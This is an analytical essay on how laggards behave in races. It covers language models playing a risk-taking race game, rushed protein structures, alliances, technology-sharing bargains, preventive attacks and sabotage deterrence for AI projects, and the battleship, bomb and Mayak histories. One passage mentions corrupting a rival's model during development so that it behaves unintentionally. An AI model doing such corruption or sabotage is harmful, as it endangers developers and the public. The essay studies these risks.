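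No group learned that its race was lost, and because the ending was uncertain, a player who was behind could usually still hope to win. After round five, a player 2 steps behind needs at least five more rounds to overtake, and the rival must play safe in all of them. The race lasts that long only a third of the time, but the player can't know in advance whether it will. The experiment therefore provides evidence about close races and about players who are behind but have some chance left, but not about what people do once they have no chance.

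Unsafe play would be hard to interpret even if some players had given up hope. A player sure of losing gains 1.4 units from every unsafe move and risks nothing, so they could be trying desperately to catch up or just collecting the extra money.

### The same race played by language models

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time and its GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 played unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Human players played unsafe 56% of the time.

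GPT-5.4-nano's average on this measure is close to the human average, but similar averages can come from very different behaviour. Individual people ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, while most models stayed within a narrow range. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven recurring patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's races all fell into just two. GPT-5.4-nano was erratic, and about half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

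The models also responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe moves nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini-3-Flash's share of unsafe moves fell from 100% to 54%. GPT-5-nano's share stayed between 12% and 15% whatever the risk, so its caution can't have been a response to risk.

Pham and colleagues examined whether the two OpenAI models, the only ones used in this analysis, played unsafe more often when they fell behind in races of three to five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's rate barely differed, at 84% when leading and 87% when last.

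The pattern for GPT-5-nano reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk. It then played unsafe 63% of the time when in the lead and 50% when in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is again because positions were earned through play, since a model that often plays unsafe tends to end up in front.

The description of the executive affected unsafe play far more than position in the race did. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This evidence suggests that a developer who wants a cautious AI agent in a race would do better to focus on the agent's instructions than on its position.

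It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven may have done much better, but without a similar test of them, we can't tell whether a model's unsafe move in last place was a strategy or a mistake in arithmetic.

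### Rushed protein structures

Scientists who race to publish choose between speed and care with their own careers at stake. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. The scores make it possible to measure the quality of a team's work separately from the importance of the protein.

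Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other to structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations than to those at the 10th. Scientists also finished the higher-ranked structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

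Adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of quality, shrank the quality gap by only about 10%, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. When Hill and Stein compared projects run by the same lead scientist, the gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, but the difference in speed was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

A further check used publicly funded groups that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and cared less about publishing first. If promising structures were lower in quality because they were harder to determine, these groups should have shown the same drop in quality. Their drop was smaller, which points to competition as a cause.

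Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment across several fields that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed the project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This is the only study here that randomly assigns a belief about a race and measures precautions, but the belief is about how much competition there is, not who is winning.

The protein data have the same gap. In Hill and Stein's model, neither scientist knows how far the other has got, so neither can know they are behind. The evidence supports the claim that racers cut corners when they expect a rival, but it doesn't show whether they would cut more or fewer if they knew the rival was well ahead.

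Much of the cost fell on other people. Later teams usually recovered the lost quality, but improving a structure generally takes a new experiment, which typically costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### What second place is worth

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much scientists lose when another team publishes first. They identified 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same structure before any of them published it. The second team received 21% fewer citations than the winner, or 44% of the two papers' total, whereas in many models of patent races the loser gets nothing.

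The penalty is larger when measured beyond the paper itself. Over the next five years, scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations to their other new work, and early-career scientists on those teams received 34% fewer. Finishing second still has substantial value.

How much haste does a penalty of this size justify? Suppose a team could publish now at 80% of the best possible quality, with a 30% chance that a rival gets there first. If it works for two more months, quality rises to 84% and the chance of being beaten rises to 40%. Following the structure of Hill and Stein's model, and leaving out its discounting of later rewards, each choice is worth

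quality × (1 − chance of being beaten × loss from coming second).

The next table uses these invented figures with three different losses.

| Loss from coming second | Publish now | Work two more months | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the winner takes everything) | 0.56 | 0.50 | Publish now |
| 59% | 0.66 | 0.64 | Publish now |
| 21% | 0.75 | 0.77 | Keep working |

The team should keep working if the loss is below about 42%. The same small gain in quality is worth the wait when the reward for second place is large, but not in a winner-takes-all race.

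The 59% in the table comes from a survey in which Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how many citations they would expect if a rival with 100 citations had beaten them to publication. The average answer implied that penalty, which is nearly three times the measured one. The scientists also estimated a 27% chance of losing a race between submission and publication. The actual rate was 3% in the full data and 8% in the cases most like the survey's scenario.

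These mistaken beliefs may explain why scientists rush even though the penalty for losing is fairly small. If so, telling them its real size could make them more careful without any change in the rewards. The same might be true of an AI company that overestimates what it would lose by coming second, but not of one that correctly expects ruin.

### Teams that learned they had lost

Some of the scientists found out that a rival had published while they were still working. Hill and Stein identified 1,778 such cases, in which a team had collected its experimental data but not yet deposited a structure. These teams are the closest match in the studies to racers who know they have lost. They took 1.4 years longer from collecting their data to releasing the structure than teams that were beaten after depositing, so they did not rush.

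The losing teams slowed down even though a long delay meant fewer citations. A losing paper released within a month of the winner's got about as many citations, while one released eight months later got about half as many. The teams seem to have used the time to compete on something other than being first. They were more likely to include several structures in one paper, and their titles put more emphasis on what the protein does and less on its shape. They also more often used a technique that builds on an existing structure, and the winner had just provided one.

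This does not prove that defeat makes people careful. Teams that gave up before depositing a structure never appear in the data, so the remaining teams are probably unusually determined. The comparison group also had less freedom to delay, because the database releases every structure within a year of its deposit. And a longer project with more structures may or may not have been checked more carefully. The result shows that racers who have lost the first prize can respond by changing their goal, provided that there is still something worth winning.

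### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigns the belief that a race is lost. An experiment that did could keep the basic moves of Fernández Domingos and Han's race and change four things.

The first change is to fix the number of rounds at ten and give one player in each pair a random head start of 0, 2 or 6 steps. A player who always plays unsafe gains at most 5 steps on a rival who always plays safe, so a trailing player can make up a head start of 2 but not 6. Because chance would decide who starts behind, the trailing players would no longer be the ones who had taken fewer risks.

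The experiment then has to vary belief separately from position. Half the players would learn the exact head start, and the other half only that it was 0, 2 or 6 steps with equal probability. All players would see each other's moves but not the running totals. Without deceiving anyone, this would produce some players who know they are 6 steps behind and others who are just as far behind but still think they might win. Players would also estimate their own chances of winning, with a small payment for accuracy, so that the experimenters could check whether the information had changed their beliefs. If the experimenters informed leaders and laggards independently, they could also see what a leader does when only one side knows that the race is already decided.

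The payoffs should also change so that safe and unsafe moves earn the same in each round, and every unsafe move carries a small risk of a disaster that wipes out both players' earnings. The loser should get, say, 50 units if there is no disaster, so that it has something to protect. A second version could keep the original rule that only a winner can suffer a setback. Comparing the two would test whether players who are hopelessly behind become more careful when their own recklessness can hurt them, as models of shared risk predict.

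Finally, each move should cost a small amount, and players should be able to sit out a round for free. Otherwise a player who had given up would still have to choose between safe and unsafe moves, and the experimenters couldn't tell giving up from being careful. In the version with shared risk, the main explanations for laggards' behaviour would then predict different results.

| Explanation | 2 steps behind and knows it | 6 steps behind and knows it |
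|---|---|---|
| Gambling to improve the odds | Plays unsafe | Sits out |
| Discouragement | Often sits out | Sits out |
| Gambling because it feels like losing | Plays unsafe | Plays unsafe |
| Copying the rival | Follows the rival's last move | Follows the rival's last move |

Pham and colleagues already have a method that would work for a version of this experiment with language models. They show a model a saved position from an earlier race and ask for a new move. They could give many copies the same position and vary only what they tell each copy about its chances. This would cost little to run, but the results would be evidence about the models, not about the people who run companies.

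The human version would need more players than the original. The gap in unsafe play between the 10% and 60% groups was about 0.34 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, an experiment needs roughly 136 independent players in each group, and more if paired players influence each other, as they seem to have done here.

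## What states do when they conclude they cannot win

A player in the experiment proposed above could race safely, race unsafely or sit out. A state has more options, because it can also change who else is racing and how far ahead they are. If it concludes that it can't win alone, it can side with the leader, join other laggards, trade away its place in the race, or try to wreck the leader's project. Each option affects the leader's incentives, so a laggard's choice can matter even if its own technology never works.

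### Joining the leader

In political science, a state bandwagons when it sides with the strongest power and balances when it joins others against that power. Politicians have often expected bandwagoning. In 1947 the American statesman Dean Acheson warned that if Greece fell under Russian control, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe (Schweller 1994, *Bandwagoning for Profit*).

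*The Origins of Alliances* (Walt, 1987) argues that states balance against a threatening country far more often than they side with it. How threatening a country is depends on its strength, but also on how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, according to Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988). Western Europe still sided with the United States, because it feared the Soviet Union more. In a technology race, a lagging country's response should likewise depend on how hostile it and the leader are, as well as on how far behind it is. A country that expects to live comfortably with the leader's victory has little reason to resist it.

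According to Schweller, Walt thinks a state is most likely to balance when it is strong enough to affect the outcome, has allies to turn to and sees the outcome as still in doubt. If any of these conditions is missing, bandwagoning becomes somewhat more likely. A state that believes the race is lost no longer sees the outcome as in doubt, so it is more likely to bandwagon.

Even a weak state may only appear to give in. In early 1946 Soviet troops occupied northern Iran, and the prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, agreed to give the Soviet Union access to Iranian oil. But he argued that parliament had to approve the deal, and that Iran couldn't elect a parliament until the troops left, which they then did. In August Qavam brought three members of the communist Tudeh Party into the cabinet, but he dismissed them in October, and parliament later rejected the oil deal. *Testing theories of alliance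 formation* points out that American support was still limited when Qavam turned against the Tudeh. The leader in a race therefore can't be sure that a laggard has stopped competing just because it has made concessions.

Schweller objects that Walt studied only states facing a serious external threat, which makes bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side, look rarer than it is. States also bandwagon because they hope to profit. In 1807 Napoleon defeated the Russian army at Friedland, then offered Tsar Alexander I more territory than Russia had before the battle. Alexander agreed to support France against Britain. Two years later, when France fought Austria, he passed up the chance to hold the balance of power between them.

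The arrangement collapsed because Napoleon kept attacking allies and neutral countries. By the summer of 1813 Russia, Prussia and Austria were fighting alongside Britain, and Schweller argues that this coalition would never have formed if Napoleon had left them alone. A laggard that joins the leader gives up much of its power to punish broken promises, so it has to trust the leader's promises before it joins. Schweller adds that a state forced to join tends to desert at the first opportunity, which gives a leader reason to offer rewards instead of threats.

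If a laggard joins the leader in a technology race, its researchers and computing power may widen the leader's lead over everyone else. In models where the actors can see how far apart they are, a wider lead lets the leader take more care without losing. But the safety of the joint project then depends on the leader, and a partner that joined for a share of the winnings may want the leader to hurry. Joining also makes the two partners cooperate more closely and gives the remaining rivals more to fear.

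### Combining against the leader

A state that can't win alone may be able to win with others. Laggards that pool their money, chips and researchers narrow the gap, which can make the leader less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity. With enmity at 0.8, a leader that is 0.6 ahead of its nearest rival chooses a safety level of 0.75. If its rivals combine and cut the gap to 0.2, the leader chooses 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 75%.

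The effect can also reverse. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, the capable laggard becomes more careful once it catches up.

Alliances require resources, though, and each member would prefer that the others provide them. In a technology race, members must also trust one another with their secrets. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* rejects the common view that great powers almost always balance against the leading power, and argues that the lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War is not puzzling. Laggards are most likely to ally when they fear the leader's victory, distrust its promises and believe that together they could still catch up.

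### Trading away a place in the race

A laggard that might still cause trouble has something to sell. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a bargain in which the laggard renounces one technology and the leader shares others. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.)

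In the model, two states do research to build up basic knowledge of AI. Any discovery that goes beyond what both states already know may be "transformative AI", which wins the race for the state that makes it. Neither state knows how many discoveries this will take. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap stays the same. When the leader develops transformative AI, it keeps the technology for itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts researching, the bargain ends permanently and both sides race.

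The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets knowledge without paying for research. The leader gives up the chance to extend its lead but secures victory and no longer has to worry about the laggard's accidents.

In one of the paper's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. Research costs 1 per period. Once the race ends, the winner gains 1 in every period and the loser loses 4. The table's figures are new calculations from the paper's rules, and they agree with the paper about which gaps allow a deal. Gains are in multiples of one period's research cost.

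| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 | The laggard prefers to race |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | The deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | The leader prefers not to share |

At a gap of 1, the laggard rejects the deal because its chance of winning is too good to give up. At a gap of 3, the laggard would accept, but the leader would rather keep its next discovery and face a race it will probably win. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect because the deal needs a gap that is neither too small nor too large.

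The gaps at which a deal is possible depend on how bad it is to lose. If the loser lost only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept at any gap, but the leader would fear a race too little to ever share. A further calculation from the same rules shows that if the loser lost 10, the deal would hold at gaps of 3 and 4. When both sides dread the other's victory more, the laggard has to be further behind before it will accept, but the leader will also keep sharing with a more distant rival, so enmity doesn't rule out this kind of bargain.

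Under other conditions, a large enough gap always prevents a race. If basic knowledge is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If accidents do enough harm, the leader may keep sharing however far ahead it is, to keep the laggard's research from hurting both of them. But if basic knowledge is valuable enough compared with the danger, the two sides race whatever the gap.

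The leader could pay the laggard to stop racing, but the laggard might not trust the leader to keep paying. The gap grows while the leader pays and keeps researching, and if the laggard would eventually be too far behind to race, the leader could stop paying without consequences. The laggard can foresee this, so it would resume racing before that point. The leader can foresee that, so it would stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal fails at the start. Payments can still work in some cases, for example if discoveries come so slowly that the laggard expects many payments before the leader stops.

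Shared knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. The laggard can rely on that threat instead of the leader's goodwill. This is a large advantage between enemies, but it requires the leader to keep strengthening a state it doesn't trust.

Stafford and Trager found that a deal between the leader and the laggard can hold even if the laggard can research in secret, provided that transformative AI is far enough away or accidents are likely or harmful enough. A deal can also hold if the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, as long as the leader shares on a fixed schedule. This second arrangement is fragile because an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

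The bargain doesn't delay transformative AI as long as the leader stays ahead, because the laggard's discoveries would only repeat what the leader already knows. It makes the race safer because ending the laggard's research halves the expected number of accidents per period. Stafford and Trager also expect the bargain to ease the pressure to cut corners, but they don't test this because states in their model can't choose a safety level.

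### The bargain over nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of states with nuclear weapons could grow enormously within a decade. Nine states have them today, although about 40 could build them. Stafford and Trager attribute the low number partly to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and received access to civilian nuclear technology.

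That bargain emerged during the negotiations. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. They included several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within ten years. The superpowers then added a duty to share equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and the UN General Assembly approved the revised draft in June 1968.

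This resembles the Goldilocks effect. The superpowers made concessions because some laggards were close to building a bomb, and most other countries accepted because they weren't close enough to prefer finishing one. The match isn't exact, since the superpowers had already won the race that other countries would leave by signing the treaty. Some countries could also give up the bomb more easily because a nuclear-armed ally protected them.

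The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a technology bargain. Swango argues that the United States hadn't committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it shared technology with some countries that hadn't joined. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to persuading others to join. They also cite research by Rebecca Davis Gibbons finding that the prospect of civilian technology led some countries to join. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements.

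Sharing was also risky. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons and eventually get them. One of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. A leader that shares technology without securing a promise of restraint may therefore create the rival it wanted to avoid.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. The treaty offered help with nuclear power to states that renounced weapons, but this did not reduce the threat each country faced from hostile neighbours. India had fought a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. The superpowers had designed the treaty mainly around their own concerns, and India had reason to refuse it because it would have let China keep its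 weapons while India renounced them.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its exit shows the drawback of letting a state that is behind keep the ability to race. That ability gives the leading states a reason to keep their promises, but it also lets the state that is behind leave with whatever it has learned.

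### Attacking before the leader wins

If a laggard fears defeat and can't get a credible deal, it may try to stop the leader while it still can. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a weaker position later. Historically, the attacker has usually been a strong but declining power that fears a rising one, but in a technology race it may be the laggard, whose last chance comes just before the leader's technology works.

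Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) found that shifts in power had only sometimes led to war. Authoritarian leaders of declining states had preferred preventive war, but no democracy had ever started one. Other scholars have questioned the finding about democracies, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 is a possible exception.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state close to superintelligence invites attack from its rivals. Many supporters of a race are motivated by the belief that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. If the leading state's rivals believe this too, they will see its project as a threat to their survival. They could attack its data centres or chip factories, perhaps on a small enough scale to avoid a nuclear war. In one war game about an AI race, the runners-up regularly ended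 up in direct military conflict.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of such a conflict, and find problems with each:

- The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they wouldn't be racing to build it, and the leader would have no need to hurry.
- The leader might hide its progress. This would be hard, because a project that large uses visible amounts of energy, equipment and staff, and spies can steal its results.
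- The rivals might think they still have a good chance of winning. But this requires a very close race, which leaves no time for precautions.

A large lead gives rivals the strongest reason to attack, so it may not make a race as safe as hoped.

The payoffs from the worked example at the start show how much a laggard's belief in defeat can matter. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of starting a war as bad as a disaster, and otherwise makes the race even again. Both sides have a safety level of 0.9. A laggard that still has a 30% chance of winning should attack only if enmity is above about 0.86. A laggard with no chance should attack if enmity is above about 0.46. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out the possibility that an attack fails without starting a war.)

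A state that is behind in the race acts on what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence, a nuclear-armed state has much less to fear from losing than Katzke and Futerman assume. But in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that a government could attack because it wrongly believes its rival is about to overcome its deterrent.

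### Deterring a race with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They argue that no superpower would accept a large disadvantage in AI, so each would disable a rival's project before it could produce a dominant system. If every state expected this, none would gain by trying to build one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

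A state could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. A laggard able to stop the leader this way would not need to hurry or win the race to protect itself. If the threat worked, both sides would slow down and have more time for precautions, even without a treaty.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this works only if each side can see what the other is building and has the means to sabotage it. A state that can't see its rival's work may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and the threat of sabotage doesn't protect a laggard that is unable to carry it out.

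*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the further problem that AI could make sabotage harder. If better surveillance and security protected the leading projects from covert sabotage and cyberattacks, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes. A state would then have to choose between accepting its rival's victory and risking a war, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

A leader has good reasons to create this situation. Mueller lists three ways to discourage attacks on an AI project: protect it, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something better than attacking. Hidden and hardened facilities protect the project, but they take away the rival's less violent options. Threatening to retaliate works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know who did it.

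Sabotage could also make a project less safe. One method in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is to corrupt a rival's model during development. If the developer didn't notice, it might deploy a system that behaves in ways nobody intended. A disaster could then harm the saboteur as well.

### Trusting the leader

A leader that wants to avoid an attack can promise to treat the losers well. Suppose that enmity is 0.2 if the leader keeps its promise and 0.9 if it doesn't. For the laggard with no chance of winning, waiting is then worth 0.72 if the promise is kept and 0.09 if it is broken. An attack would cancel the promise and is worth about 0.35, so the laggard should wait if it thinks the leader is at least 41% likely to keep its word.

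A laggard may struggle to believe a leader's promise if nobody could enforce it after the leader has won. That helps explain the appeal of knowledge sharing, which gives the laggard something at each stage and lets it resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Bandwagoning requires more trust, since the laggard may be unable to re-enter the race.

Katzke and Futerman argue that states could agree not to build superintelligence at all. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race if the other races. With payoffs that fit this description, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race between both is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the last two payoffs, which contradicts its text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than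 11% likely to do the same.

That low figure depends on a state gaining little by racing alone. If it gained 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it gained more than 10, it would race even if its rival were certain to hold back. Katzke and Futerman set the gain low because they expect a lone racer to risk war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home. A government that thinks it can manage those risks will need much more confidence in its rival before it holds back.

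Inspections could provide some of it, but experts disagree about whether they would work. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies would have a commercial reason to comply if the cartel shut violators out of valuable markets.

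## Lost races that stopped and lost races that went on: battleships, the bomb and the Moon

By 1913 Germany had little hope of catching up with British sea power, and it cut its spending on new warships. The Soviet Union lost the race to build the first atomic bomb in August 1945, but its bomb programme sped up. It lost the race to land the first people on the Moon in July 1969, and its Moon programme carried on for five more years and then ended.

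The danger was different in each race. A plutonium plant can poison its workers and neighbours, and a rocket can kill its crew. The main danger in the battleship race was war, so the evidence about caution in that race comes from how the two governments treated each other.

### Battleships: who thought Germany had lost?

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval office, wanted two capital ships (battleships and the faster battle cruisers) for every three British ones, according to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015). He expected a fleet of that size to force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power.

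Britain outbuilt Germany instead. It entered the war in 1914 with 45 modern capital ships in service or under construction, against Germany's 26. Bönker writes that clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost at once who would win, but that German navy leaders struggled to admit it until 1914.

In February 1913, in the most public sign of a German retreat, Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept 16 British dreadnoughts (the modern type of battleship) for every 10 German ones. This gave up very little, because the original target of two German ships for every three British ones already allowed Britain 15 for every 10. With 26 German ships, the old ratio allowed Britain 39 and the new one about 42, and Britain ended up with more than either. Still, a New York Times report, reproduced in *Germany Accepts British Fleet Ratio* (2013), called the statement a triumph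 for Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, and one German newspaper took it to mean that the two countries had reached an agreement.

Tirpitz sounded much gloomier in October 1913. Britain's lead and parliament's shift of money from the navy to the army threatened to leave the whole fleet policy "in vain", according to 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*. By the spring of 1914 Tirpitz had concluded that building more ships would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead. Maurer (2014) reports that Kaiser Wilhelm II still wanted more. There was therefore no single moment when "Germany" came to believe it had lost.

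### How Britain tried to dishearten its rival

Churchill set out to make Germany lose hope. He wrote in February 1912 that nothing would dishearten Germany more surely than proof that all its efforts would leave it "more hopelessly behind-hand". The next month he promised two British capital ships for every one that Germany added to its programme.

Suppose that Germany has 10 ships and Britain 16. If Germany adds two and Britain adds four, the German fleet falls from 62.5% of the British fleet's size to 60%, so building more ships would leave Germany relatively weaker. The leader in the contest model used the same method when it committed to high effort so that its rival would quit.

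Germany shifted spending from its navy to its army. The shipbuilding budget fell by 15% after 1911, while army spending rose from £46.9 million in 1911 to £78.3 million in 1913, according to 1914-1918-Online. The 1913 army bill cost a one-off 895 million marks plus 184 million a year, according to Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*. The one-off sum was nearly twice what Germany spent on its navy that year.

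Belief in defeat was only one reason for this. Germany's national government could tax only consumption until 1913 and had to borrow half the money for its new dreadnoughts. War in the Balkans in 1912 and 1913 also made a land war look more likely. Some critics had argued from early on, before the cuts, that Britain was too rich to beat, but Tirpitz seems to have despaired partly because the navy lost funding.

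### A thaw without a treaty

In March 1913 Churchill told Parliament that relations with Germany had "sensibly improved", but warned against reading too much into friendly German speeches. Germany had already approved three more capital ships for that year, and he expected work on them to start without delay.

Britain also slowed its dreadnought construction slightly. Hansard's *Mr Churchill's Statement* measures this construction in ship-months, the number of ships multiplied by the months of work on each. The figure fell from 146 in 1912–13 to a planned 134 in 1913–14. The naval budget still rose because ships were getting bigger, prices and wages were rising, and the navy was paying for new services such as aircraft and oil fuel.

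Maurer (1992), in *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914*, argues that after 1912 the British and German governments concluded that they both gained from mutual restraint in building battleships. Churchill's policy of matching German increases and cuts helped maintain that restraint. The Spectator reported Churchill as saying that the two sides had reached "an independent coincidence of opinion" about the sizes of their fleets without making a bargain.

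Germany refused to turn this restraint into an agreement. Churchill publicly proposed a "naval holiday", a pause in building, three times before the war. In the first version, Britain would cancel five capital ships if Germany cancelled three. These terms seemed to favour Germany, which was behind, but the Kaiser insisted that he alone would decide the size of his fleet. Tirpitz feared that the idea would help his opponents in parliament, and the German government wanted a political understanding with Britain first. A government can thus accept second place in practice but refuse to commit to it in writing.

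The restraint may also have had little to do with the naval race. Otte (2013) argues in *Détente 1914* that British policy towards Germany depended mainly on relations with Russia, and that Russia's recovery after 1912 explains the attempts at friendship. On that view, Britain and Germany would have had reason to get on better even if the naval race had still been close.

Accepting defeat did not make the German navy's leaders cautious either. In October 1913 Tirpitz thought that Germany might have to "roll the dice" in a war, according to a biographer whom 1914-1918-Online cites. His chief aide wrote in May 1914 that British superiority forced Germany to stake even more on attack. That spring Tirpitz asked for another 150 to 200 million marks to prepare the fleet for a sudden offensive, but the chancellor held off the request.

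Bönker says that the outcome of the naval race added to a panic among German elites that their country was losing its place as a world power. He says the race didn't cause the decision for war in 1914, but he regards this panic as a necessary condition for the risks Germany took that July. Germany spent less on shipbuilding and built fewer ships, but the danger of war did not fall.

### The bomb: why the Soviet Union sped up

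After an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, it was clear in Moscow that the United States had won the race to build the first one. Two weeks later Stalin put the small Soviet project under a powerful committee headed by Lavrenty Beria, his security chief. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

The end of the Second World War would have freed people and money for the Soviet bomb project anyway, and occupied Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied uranium that it badly needed. But Stalin set up the committee before Japan signed its surrender, so Hiroshima probably explains the timing.

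The Soviet Union still gained a great deal by getting the bomb second. A country with even a few atomic bombs can threaten terrible retaliation, and the United States couldn't cancel that threat by building more bombs of its own. The value of a battleship, by contrast, depended on the size of the rival's fleet. "In the sphere of naval competition everything is relative," Churchill told Parliament in 1913. Britain could make extra German ships nearly worthless by building two for each of them.

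Getting the bomb sooner also still mattered to the Soviet Union after the United States had built it first. Suppose that Soviet leaders saw a 3% chance (an invented figure), in each year without a bomb, of a nuclear attack or of having to give in to a nuclear threat. Delaying the bomb by a year to install better shielding would then mean another year of that risk, regardless of who had been first. In a winner-takes-all race, a racer that had already lost would gain nothing by finishing a year sooner.

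The Soviet Union was careful about one risk, that its first bomb would fail. Its scientists had their own design, which promised to be lighter and more powerful, but they first copied the American plutonium bomb, which spies had described and which was known to work. They tested their own design in 1951. A country that only needs a working weapon has good reason to choose the dependable method, while one trying to overtake a rival may need to gamble.

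### What the haste did to workers and neighbours

The plutonium came from Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals that began operating in 1948 while its technology was still being developed. Until 1953, workers there received an average of about 200 milligrays (a unit of absorbed radiation) or more a year from sources outside the body, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*. That is about ten times the yearly average that international guidelines now allow for radiation workers, and forty times the highest yearly average at Mayak's main plants in the two decades before the study.

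| Measure | Figure for Mayak workers |
|---|---|
| Average dose from gamma rays in 1951 | 0.3 sieverts, about 15 times today's guideline |
| Share whose total gamma dose exceeded 1 sievert | 17% |
| Highest total external doses | Up to 10 grays |
| Cases of acute radiation sickness | 43 among 22,377 workers |

The gamma-ray figures come from *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers*, and the count of acute cases comes from *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*. For gamma rays, one gray is roughly equal to one sievert.

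These figures leave out the plutonium that workers breathed in. Intake was highest between 1949 and 1958, when workers had no individual respirators. The plant didn't systematically test their urine for plutonium until the early 1970s, according to *Radiation Risks of Leukemia, Lymphoma and Multiple Myeloma Incidence*, so most exposed workers never had their dose measured.

Much of the contamination spread beyond the site. From 1949 to 1956 Mayak discharged about 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa River, along which nearly 30,000 villagers lived. In 1957 a tank of waste overheated and exploded, spreading radioactive material over thousands of square kilometres. The authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people.

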